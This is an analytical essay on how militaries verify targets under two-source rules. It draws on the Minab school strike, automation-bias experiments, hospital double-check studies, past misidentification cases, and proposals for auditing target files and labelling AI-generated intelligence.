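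The US has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike, although Bloomberg's sources say some Pentagon staff knew within hours that American forces had carried it out. President Trump first denied responsibility. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* reports that he said in June that "Mistakes are made". In July he told Fox News that he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what happened. The official position is that the US does not target civilians and that the investigation continues.

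An early internal review reportedly blamed human error and not the technology. Völkerrechtsblog objects that the two are hard to separate when software shapes what people see, and argues that commanders must verify the reliability of their AI systems as well as the target. The record at Minab supports this objection. People created the classification, did not correct it, and decided how much to trust the software and how little time to allow. But without the software they would have had to spend longer on the list, and someone might have looked at the building.

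The latest disclosures came in mid-October 2026, when a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, repeated that investigators had found flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and an over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon still had "no updates to announce". The date of the newest picture in the target file remains secret. If it was taken before the wall went up, nobody who relied on that file could have seen the school; otherwise, someone had the evidence and missed it.

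## How often do checks fail when time is short?

No armed force appears to have published a failure rate for a two-source rule. Public information about Kunduz, Gaza and Minab covers attacks and procedures that drew complaints, but does not show how many targets went through the same checks without trouble.

A useful rate requires three numbers: how many targets commanders approved, how many of those lacked the required second source, and how many were wrong. Suppose an army approves 1,000 targets in a month. Fifty lack a second source, and 15 of those are wrong. Of the 950 that comply with the rule, 95 are wrong. The army could truthfully report 95 per cent compliance, but 95 of the 110 wrong targets complied. Full compliance would have prevented only about ten mistakes, even if the missing source fully explains the higher error rate among the 50.

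The number of wrong targets is the hardest figure to obtain, because someone has to establish after the attack who was in the building. Comparing targets that had a second source with those that didn't can also mislead. If analysts mostly omit the second source when a target is urgent, the targets without one may have been harder to identify anyway.

How the check failed also matters. Someone with authority may waive the rule, as reportedly happened in Israel after October 2023. An analyst may skip the check while the rule still stands. Or someone may do the check but not independently, for example by rereading the first analyst's evidence after hearing his conclusion. A waiver should leave an order, and a skipped check leaves a gap in the file or a false signature. A check that wasn't independent leaves a file that looks complete, so it is the easiest failure to miss.

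### How much labour a check takes

Israeli analysts took from three minutes to five hours to vet a target that Habsora or Lavender had recommended, according to The Washington Post. The table applies that range to 100 proposed targets a day, the output Kohavi claimed for Habsora.

| Time spent on each target | Analyst-hours a day | Analysts needed, on eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 5 | 1 |
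| 30 minutes | 50 | 7 |
| 5 hours | 500 | 63 |

A large army could manage 500 hours of this work a day. About 300 soldiers staffed the Israeli target centre around the clock early in the war. If 100 of them had each vetted targets for eight hours a day, they could have spent eight hours on each target at 100 proposals a day, or 24 minutes at 2,000. A shortage of analysts is therefore a poor justification for three-minute reviews at 100 targets a day, though a better one at 2,000. Nobody has published how many proposals reached the analysts each day.

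A backlog can weaken a check without anyone deciding to weaken it. Suppose 100 targets arrive each day, each needs five hours of work, and the staff have 400 hours a day. They finish 80 a day, so after ten days 200 are waiting. The commander can find more analysts or accept the delay, but the staff can also keep up with new arrivals by spending only four hours on each target. They will probably cut the hour from the longest step, which is often the search for a source that nobody has consulted yet.

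Extra analysts don't shorten every delay. Reading a new satellite picture may take three minutes, but the satellite may not pass over the target until the afternoon.

Pressure to find new targets tends to grow as a war goes on. In Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026), a former senior military official said that after about two weeks a force is working through its prepared list and commanders start demanding new targets. This happened in Gaza, where the army turned to Habsora when its target bank ran low. In The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026), Noah Sylvia of RUSI described similar pressure on commanders in the Iran war. Analysts therefore have the least time per target when the targets they knew best are no longer on the list.

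More targets also mean more mistakes, even if the checks stay just as good. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, contrasts a human process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. If one target in ten were wrong in both cases, the human process would produce ten wrong targets a year and the AI system five a day.

### Double-checks in hospitals

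Hospitals come closest to having a measured failure rate for two-person checks. Many require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) reports observations of 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of those doses.

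| What the second nurse did | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Checked independently | 36 | 1.0% |
| Checked after the first nurse had shared information that might influence her | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Did not check, or did not finish | 231 | 6.5% |

An auditor would have found 93.5 per cent compliance by counting completed checks, but 1 per cent by counting independent checks.

This can happen even when nurses are diligent, because the natural way to ask a colleague for a check ("five millilitres for bed four, can you look?") also tells her the answer.

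The required double-checks had no detectable effect on errors. The odds of an error were 11 per cent lower with a double-check, but the margin of uncertainty ran from 35 per cent lower to 21 per cent higher. Only 36 checks were independent, too few to show whether independent checking would have worked. Each check at the hospital took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses, and nearly all of that time went on checks with no measurable benefit.

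Optional checks did better. Where the rules did not require a second nurse, nurses still asked for one for 416 of 1,577 doses, and the odds of an error were 29 per cent lower for those doses. Perhaps they asked when something bothered them, and both nurses then paid attention. But nurses who volunteer for a check may be more careful in general, so the check may not explain the whole difference.

*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 studies, found that nurses performed required double-checks anywhere from about half the time to almost always, depending on the hospital. Interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a free second nurse hindered the checks. In one study, nurses consciously skipped the check when the risk seemed low or they trusted a colleague. Junior nurses may also hesitate to question a senior colleague's preparation, a problem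 that armies presumably share.

In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation with planted errors, participants performed a median of only one of the seven double-check steps. They still caught or avoided a median of six of the eight errors and hazards, so people can notice many mistakes even when they skip most of the procedure.

The comparison with targeting is limited because a nurse has a written prescription to compare with the medicine and a patient in front of her, and nobody is trying to deceive her. An analyst may never learn whether he was right. The second nurse is also a reviewer, not a second source, so the hospital figures are relevant to two officers reading the same file, but much less so to an informant and an intercept. The 1 per cent figure comes from a single hospital and should not be applied to an army. In targeting too, colleagues who work side by side will probably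 share their answers unless the procedure stops them.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* describes an early experiment on it, in which participants looked at scanning results and picked out a terrorist from a group of people. Almost nobody chose person C, but when the researchers told another group of participants that an AI had identified C, 35 per cent chose him.

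Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed 135 people a series of eight images, each for about two-thirds of a second. Four were marked as enemies and four as civilian allies. The participants then had to remember how one image had been marked, and a robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their answer 58 per cent of the time. Their initial answers were right in 72 per cent of trials, but they were right only 54 per cent of the time after the robot disagreed.

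The participants retained some judgement. If they had reversed right and wrong answers equally often, their accuracy would have fallen to about 46 per cent. They were also less sure of the answers they gave up than of the ones they kept. Although the images were shown only briefly, the participants could take as long as they liked to decide, so the experiment is evidence more about uncertainty than about deadlines.

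Newer studies with military participants have found less deference. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education. The participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice, the researchers estimated that cadets switched to the AI's answer 8.3 per cent of the time when it was wrong, against 18.2 per cent for civilians. (The paper also gives 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, apparently because those figures include rounds in which the AI was right.)

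The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools became much more familiar, so military training may not explain the whole difference. Every round also had a time limit, so the study does not show how the cadets would have done with five minutes.

The cadets switched answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told that testing was still under way. It made little difference whether the adviser was a person or a machine. The advice in this experiment was right or wrong at random whatever the description, though paying attention to testing is sensible. An army that tells its analysts a tool is well tested should expect them to follow it more often, including when it is wrong.

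Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 per cent of rounds, which would be a serious problem of too little trust in the AI rather than too much. I would discount that figure if they did not also cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 even though, according to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian.

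The 44 per cent figure probably overstates the cadets' distrust, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. The number of rounds analysed is about what one would expect if those rounds were included.

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues found no sign of deference to AI in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* They showed 81 Australian trainee officers video clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached their colleagues with a gun, a phone or a camera. The trainees had to decide whether to shoot. Some clips carried labels like those that image-recognition software produces, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels made no detectable difference, though a study of 81 people could miss a small effect.

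The results are consistent if people follow wrong advice mainly when they cannot see the answer for themselves. The trainee officers could look at the man's hands, while Holbrook's participants had only their uncertain memories. An analyst deciding whether a man belongs to an armed group is more like Holbrook's participants, because membership is not visible on a screen. Unlike them, he can look for more evidence if he has time.

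*Black Box Warfare* (2026), the largest military experiment so far, used a replica of a real targeting system. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part. Shereshevsky, who ran the study with two colleagues, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if many civilians might die. The difference disappeared when participants had more detailed information about the target. He found no evidence of automation bias, but stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

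This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically trust a machine more than a colleague. But the published summaries compare approval rates and do not report how often participants caught a wrong recommendation. People can prefer human advice and still approve too many bad targets, whether a person or a machine recommends them. It is also unclear whether an experiment reproduces the fatigue of the twentieth hour of a shift, or the anger that Israeli officers described after 7 October.

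People may also follow a colleague's advice as readily as a machine's. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 American cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then asked them to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. Thirty changed their answer after the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, and the proportion was almost the same for robot and human advisers. When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 28 of the thirty changed again. The dilemma had no correct answer, so the changes were not errors, but a reviewer who defers this easily to the latest opinion adds little to that opinion.

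Few of these experiments varied the time available. One that did was *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study. Time pressure did not make participants follow wrong AI advice more often, but their performance suffered more when they did. The AI's help also seemed to reduce the decline that time pressure caused when people worked alone. If the same holds for targeting, hurried analysts may do better on average with software than without it, but worse when the software is wrong.

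### Misidentification in military records

Military records show what share of civilian deaths result from mistaken identity, which is not the same as how often checks fail. Larry Lewis, an analyst who studied civilian casualties for the US military, attributed about half of those that American forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. In the other cases, forces typically hit the intended target and harmed civilians nearby. Confirming the target's identity with a second source would not have prevented that harm.

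The share of cases found to involve misidentification depends heavily on who investigates. Azmat Khan examined Pentagon files on air strikes in Iraq and Syria for The New York Times in 2021. In its own assessments, the military found misidentification in only about 4 per cent of the cases. At the sites Khan visited, it was a major factor in 17 per cent of incidents, which accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. Her sites were not a random sample, but the gap suggests that an army that relies on its own files will undercount misidentifications. After a strike, assessors may have only the same analysts and video that led to the misidentification.

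We can't calculate a failure rate from any of these figures without the number of attacks. If misidentification caused 20 incidents, the rate would be 2 per cent for 1,000 attacks or 10 per cent for 200. Some mistakes are never counted, because a man whom everyone wrongly believed to be a fighter may still be recorded as one.

### The second pilot over northern Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over the no-fly zone in northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The fighters fired about eight minutes after the lead pilot first reported a radar contact.

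Several checks should have protected the helicopters. The fighters electronically queried the helicopters' transponders, but the helicopters were using the code for flights outside the zone, so the query did not identify them as friendly. The crew of an AWACS radar aircraft had tracked the helicopters earlier but did not warn the fighters about them. The lead pilot could easily have taken the lack of a friendly signal and the lack of a warning as two separate signs that the helicopters were hostile.

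The lead pilot then flew past and announced that the helicopters were Hinds, a Soviet-designed type that Iraq used. The Black Hawks carried external fuel tanks, which made their outline more like a Hind's. He asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman made his own pass and answered "Tally two", meaning that he could see two aircraft. The lead pilot took this as confirmation, and both men fired. The wingman later told investigators that he had not positively identified the helicopters.

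Only one of the two pilots who looked had made an identification. The wingman knew the expected answer before his pass, like the second nurse who hears the dose before she checks it. He was also the lead pilot's squadron commander, so the lead may have found it natural to treat his failure to object as agreement.

Asking "What type are they?" would have been a better check than asking him to confirm Hinds, because it would have made "I can't tell" an obvious answer. There was probably time to ask, since the helicopters were slow and were not attacking anyone, and another pass would have taken a minute or two.

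### Eight hours above Kabul

American forces had hours to check a target in Kabul on 29 August 2021. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and commanders expected another attack. They had intelligence that the attackers would use a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city. Drone operators followed one for about eight hours and then destroyed it with a missile. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

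Ahmadi had spent the day giving colleagues lifts and running errands, and had filled containers with water to take home. People who already believed he was a bomber took the stops for meetings with accomplices and the containers for explosives. But an aid worker's day would have looked much the same from above, so these observations had likelihood ratios close to 1. Eight hours of video had mostly shown that the same man was still driving the same car. An analyst who treated ten such observations as independent, and multiplied the odds that he was a bomber by 1.5 for each, would have increased those odds by a factor of about 58.

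Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reviewed the strike and found no violation of the law of war. He blamed execution errors combined with communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. He also found that video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the missile launch, though he thought the child was easy to miss in real time.

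Said recommended that strike teams include someone whose job is to challenge the emerging conclusion. Someone who watched the video without knowing that the man in the Corolla was under suspicion might have described him as driving people to work and carrying water.

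## How is compliance audited, and what can an audit show?

Armed forces mostly audit attack decisions after something has gone visibly wrong. Said's review of the Kabul strike was typical. It began after journalists had shown that the driver worked for an aid organisation, and it examined one attack in detail. Such an inquiry can explain a mistake, but it can't show how often analysts break a two-source rule.

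### The bodies that check

| Check | Who conducts it | What triggers it | Records available | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File review before approval | Intelligence officers and lawyers | Every proposed target | The target file | Normally nothing |
| System logs | The unit that runs the software, or its supplier | Someone asking for them | Who opened, changed or approved an entry, and when | Normally nothing |
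| US civilian-casualty assessment | The command that made the attack | A report of harm | Strike records, video, outside allegations | Totals and some summaries |
| US command investigation | An officer whom a commander appoints | The commander's order | Files, logs, interviews | Whatever the military releases |
| Inspector general | The Pentagon's or a service's own inspectors | A complaint, a request or their own decision | Broad, with limits on sensitive operations | Some reports, often redacted |
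| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Auditors who work for Congress | A law or a request from Congress | Broad, but weaker for intelligence | Most unclassified reports |
| Israel's fact-finding mechanism | Officers outside the chain of command | An allegation about a serious incident | Military records and interviews | Selected findings |

System logs could reveal a lot about how hastily analysts work. Israeli analysts could click through to the information behind a prediction, so a record of those clicks would show how often they did. It would not show whether an analyst understood the information or had already heard the answer from a colleague. A military may also need its supplier's help to interpret the logs. Tech Policy Press notes that Palantir owns Maven and licenses it to the US Army, and argues that such arrangements discourage the military from developing its own expertise.

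Inspectors general have more distance from the officers who approved an attack, though they still belong to the same department. The US defence secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from examining sensitive operational plans or intelligence, but must explain why to Congress. In the Kabul case, the Air Force inspector general presented his main findings in public about two months after the strike, but the full report stayed classified.

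The GAO mostly examines what Congress asks it to. In 2024 it reviewed the Pentagon's plan for reducing civilian harm, a programme audit that did not cover individual target files. The *House Armed Services Committee Minority Summary for the Fiscal Year 2027*, the Democrats' summary of the 2027 defence bill, lists a GAO report on AI at military repair depots and an inspector general's report on complaints of insider trading on prediction markets during the Iran war. Congress could also ask either body to examine a sample of target files.

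Israel's General Staff set up its fact-finding mechanism in 2014. Its officers collect the facts of an incident and pass them to the military's chief lawyer, who decides whether to open a criminal investigation. The mechanism can work quickly. Four days after Israeli drones killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers in April 2024, the military dismissed two officers and announced that the attack had resulted from mistaken identification and had broken its own procedures.

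That case was unusual. Action on Armed Violence, a British research group, found press reports of 52 incidents between October 2023 and June 2025 that the Israeli military said it had investigated or would investigate. These included alleged abuse of detainees as well as air strikes. In 46 of the 52, the military had either closed the case without finding fault or announced no outcome. One case had led to a prison sentence. Some of the open cases may have progressed since then without an announcement.

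### An audit of the software

Israel has also audited its tools. Two former senior military leaders told The Washington Post that an internal audit found that some AI systems for processing Arabic were inaccurate and failed to interpret key slang words and phrases. This may be the audit that, according to another account in the investigation, found a language tool less accurate than a human officer. The audit's date, the number of messages tested and the error rate remain unpublished.

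An army can audit the software that processes its intelligence reports before anyone has been harmed, and one finding applies to every report the software handles. For instance, if the software misreads a slang word, it can introduce the same error into intercepts from two people who have never met, and nothing in the target file would reveal it. The audit could show when the two-source rule gives little protection even if analysts follow it, but not whether they followed it.

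Someone has to be able to recognise the mistakes, though. Three people told the newspaper that Unit 8200 had been restructuring around engineers and cutting its Arabic specialists, who were presumably best able to find such mistakes.

### The unpublished inquiry into Minab

The American military normally assesses the results of a strike in three phases. After the missiles hit the school in Minab, staff finished the first two phases within a week, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, a summary of a CNN report from July 2026. These phases covered basic questions, such as whether the missiles had hit and damaged the intended target. The missiles apparently had, so the strike was a success by that measure.

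In the third phase, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, re-examine all the available intelligence. Three sources told CNN that by early July military leaders had not ordered this phase, although it almost always follows a notable strike. One source said it could not happen during the separate investigation into the attack.

Another source said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when the agency produced an assessment that undermined President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. The agency's director later lost his job. Both explanations could be true. The agency would not have been an ideal auditor anyway, because the outdated data on the school reportedly came from its own records.

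Admiral Cooper, Centcom's commander, ordered the main investigation in March, and a general from outside Centcom conducted it. The general had some independence, but in April he delivered his findings to Centcom, whose strike he had examined. An official told CNN that the delay continued because the mistakes went back years and needed further study. ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the inquiry was believed to have been completed in May. Officials involved told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for several months.

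Centcom let only a few officers see the interviews, according to CNN's sources, although commanders who were still attacking Iran could have used them. This secrecy was a problem even on purely military grounds. If old records had put one school on the target list, other files from the same database needed checking while the strikes continued.

In October, Bloomberg's sources said that Defense Secretary Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said in the same Straits Times article that the investigation was ongoing. By early December, more than nine months after the strike, no news outlet appeared to have reported a release.

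### Can Congress force its release?

Members of both parties have tried to use the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, to obtain the report. The House committee's version would require the Pentagon to submit the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The Senate version, as ABC News describes it, would limit the defence secretary's office to 25 per cent of its travel funds until he submits unredacted investigations with their supporting documents. The Senate requirement covers Minab and three American attacks in Yemen in April 2025, including one on a port that killed at least 70 people.

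The House version has a gap because the 30 days do not begin while the Pentagon calls the investigation ongoing. The Senate version avoids this by freezing the money until the documents arrive, though the department could still withhold them if it were willing to give up some travel. Both provisions cover only delivery to lawmakers, so the public might still see very little.

The House passed its bill 216 to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In early December, negotiators were still working on the final text, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*, and it was unclear whether either provision would survive. The Democrats won both chambers in November. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) notes that they have promised intense oversight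 of the Pentagon, so the new Congress may demand the report even if this bill does not require it.

A released report may also settle less than lawmakers hope. The Army investigated an Iranian drone attack that killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait on 1 March, the day after the Minab strike. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* describes a report of nearly 400 pages that the Army had presented to the families but not made public, and which concluded that the military had made "every effort" to prevent the deaths. The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) adds that more than 50 pages were completely blank and that the conclusion conflicts with some of the soldiers' sworn statements in the same report.

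In The Times of Israel's *US Army probe finds Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait*, an American official said the investigators were establishing facts and circumstances, and that looking for wrongdoing would have required a different approach. The readable parts of the report recommend no discipline, but this does not show that everyone followed the rules, because the investigators were not trying to determine that. The same caution will apply to the Minab report. If it does not mention how many independent sources supported the target, no conclusion can be drawn from the omission unless the investigator asked about it.

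### Why investigations cannot give a breach rate

Suppose an army makes 10,000 attacks in a year. People report civilian harm from 60 of them, and investigators find that 30 of the 60 lacked a required second source. Half of the investigated attacks broke the rule, but that is almost no evidence about the other 9,940. If all of those complied, the overall breach rate was 0.3 per cent. If 5 per cent of them also lacked a second source, there were 527 breaches and the rate was 5.3 per cent.

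Reported harm is an unreliable sign of whether the rules were broken. An attack on a correctly identified fighter can follow every rule on sources and still kill his neighbours. An analyst can also skip the second source and still be right about the target, in which case no one complains or opens the file. Such breaches matter because the same habit will eventually lead to a mistaken attack.

In 2017 the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal surveyed three areas of Iraq and investigated the air strikes they could identify there, whether or not anyone had complained. They found that one in five of the American-led coalition's strikes in those areas had killed a civilian. The coalition acknowledged civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes, or about one in 157. The three areas were not a random sample of Iraq, and a civilian death does not prove that any rule was broken. But the thirtyfold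 difference suggests that investigating only after a credible report misses many of the strikes that kill civilians.

Incident reporting for AI would have the same weakness. A draft from the House Armed Services Committee would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities in the Defense Department. The programme could uncover faults worth fixing, but the number of reports would depend on how many people noticed a fault and were willing to report it. A review of a whole practice can also examine problems that nobody reported. In December 2025, Canada's independent intelligence watchdog, NSIRA, listed one such review as in progress, the *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025).

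### What 300 files can show

To estimate a breach rate, auditors need a random sample from a complete list of approved targets. An outsider should draw the sample so that the unit can't choose its best files. The auditors also need each file as it stood when the target was approved, since someone could add a missing source later.

Suppose they draw 300 files and find no breaches. That is encouraging, but the true rate need not be zero. If 1 per cent of all files broke the rule, the chance of drawing 300 without a breach would be:

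0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

If 1 per cent of files breached the two-source rule, a random sample of 300 would still contain no breaches about 5 per cent of the time. Auditors who find no breaches in 300 files can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the breach rate is below about 1 per cent. Among 10,000 targets, that would still allow roughly 100 breaches. When a sample contains no breaches, dividing three by the number of files gives the approximate upper limit, so lowering the limit to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 files with no breaches.

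The method is more informative when breaches are common. If 30 of the 300 files showed a breach, the estimated breach rate would be 10 per cent, plus or minus roughly 3 percentage points. At five hours per file, the audit would take 1,500 hours, which ten people could finish in about a month. That seems a modest effort for an army that can staff a target centre with 300 soldiers.

A random sample may contain too few of the cases that matter most. If 2 per cent of targets stand next to a school, a random sample of 300 files will include about six such targets. Auditors should draw extra files from such groups and report the results separately.

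The result also depends on what the auditors count as a breach. If they only counted completed checks, they could miss how few were independent, as with the nurses' double-checks, so they would have to trace each item in a file to its origin.

### Testing whether two sources are independent

An army can test independence directly by comparing two sources' mistakes. Suppose that, of 1,000 candidates that later proved invalid, each source had wrongly reported 100 as targets. If the errors were independent, the second source would have repeated roughly one in ten of the first source's 100 mistakes, so the two would share roughly 10. If they shared 50, that would be strong evidence that their errors were not independent.

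| | Second source wrong | Second source right |
|---|---|---|
| **First source wrong** | 50 | 50 |
| **First source right** | 50 | 850 |

The correlation between the errors is the excess of joint errors over the expected share, divided by the largest excess possible at these error rates:

(0.05 − 0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.04 ÷ 0.09 ≈ 0.44

A value of 0 would mean that the errors were unrelated, and 1 that the sources always made the same mistakes. Chance would usually produce between 5 and 15 joint errors here, so 50 is far too many to attribute to chance.

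In the earlier example of one source copying another, this result corresponds to copying in about 44 per cent of cases. With two positive reports, the probability that the target is valid would be about 47 per cent instead of 81 per cent. The army could then discount that pair of sources or require a third.

The hard part is finding out which candidate targets were invalid. Both sources must have examined every candidate, and someone must check by other means whether each one was valid, including those that were rejected. If the army discovers invalid candidates only when the second source contradicts the first, the sample will contain no cases where both sources were wrong, and the sources will look perfect even if their errors are strongly correlated.

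As a test, auditors could add the records of known schools and clinics to the candidate targets, with their classification removed, and check which sources and models classified them as military. They would have to keep these records well away from the real strike list, because test data can get into live systems, as happened in 1979 when training data reached NORAD's live warning computer.

### What a checkable target file would record

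Auditors can do little of this with a file that records only "two sources". A more useful file for the warehouse on the mill road might look like this:

| Field | Example entry | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | An armed group stores rockets in the building | Whether both sources support this claim or only the location |
| Original source of each item | Informant 41; a driver's intercepted call | Whether the driver got the story from the informant |
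| Date of each item | Last inside on 3 March; call on 20 March | Whether either is too old |
| Processing steps | Interpreter B; automatic transcription; one map database for both | Whether one faulty step could mislead both |
| Contrary evidence | Drone flights on 22 and 24 March saw no loading | Whether the analyst kept the failed checks |
| Waivers | Major D waived the need for a recent picture at 14.10 on 25 March | Whether he had the authority, and whether he used it before the attack |

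Published American proposals cover parts of such a file. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would require intelligence agencies to label AI outputs that could inform lethal targeting. The label would identify the system, the task it performed and a person who could answer questions about its data, and it would have to stay visible to later users. The committee approved the bill by 14 votes to 3 in May 2026.

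These labels would have helped the Israeli commanders who could not tell software findings from human ones. They would not show that two labelled findings came from the same intercept, because a label describes the processing, not the original source. The requirement also applies to data on the intelligence agencies' own systems, so it is unclear whether a label would have to stay attached when the data is transferred to a military command's software.

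Another section orders a study of whether agencies should mark intelligence that AI has generated or materially changed, and how to preserve it from collection to use. A third requires a review of every intelligence workflow in which AI informs lethal targeting. The report to Congress would have to explain whether users are told which databases a tool can and can't access. At Minab, such a notice might have warned staff that Maven could not have used the analyst's note from 2019.

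The bill also calls for the director of national intelligence to consider detailed logs of the actions and inputs of AI agents. But its definition of an agent excludes software that only advises a human operator, so the provision would not cover a system that recommends a building for attack and leaves the decision to an officer, however much the officer relied on it.

### Secrecy, workload and delay

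The need for secrecy is the most serious objection to keeping better records. A leaked file that named an informant could get him killed, and an enemy who knew exactly what counted as two sources could try to fake both. Using permanent codes instead of names would reduce the danger to informants, and auditors with security clearances could read the files without publishing them. An army could then release the sample size, method and breach rate, and an enemy would learn very little from these. Secrecy can also protect officials from embarrassment. CNN's sources said Centcom and the Pentagon were restricting even basic planning information that the services had previously shared.

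The workload depends on whether analysts or software fill in the file. If an analyst had to type the extra fields by hand and took five minutes per target, 100 targets a day would take about eight hours, one person's shift. Software could fill in most of the dates and processing steps automatically. It could not do the harder task of finding out where an intercepted caller had heard his story, but a two-source rule already requires that work to establish that the sources are independent. Analysts who expect an audit may also stop writing down their doubts. Commanders could counter this by punishing analysts more severely for leaving out contrary evidence than for an honest mistake.

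Delay matters most for targets that appear at short notice. A crew watching a launcher prepare to fire cannot wait for someone to complete the record's six fields, and a sensible rule would let them act and finish it afterwards. The record should then show the times of each entry and of the attack. Without both, an auditor could not distinguish a second source that supported the decision from one found a week later. Vietnamese officials could create a similar problem by issuing a warrant after the arrest.
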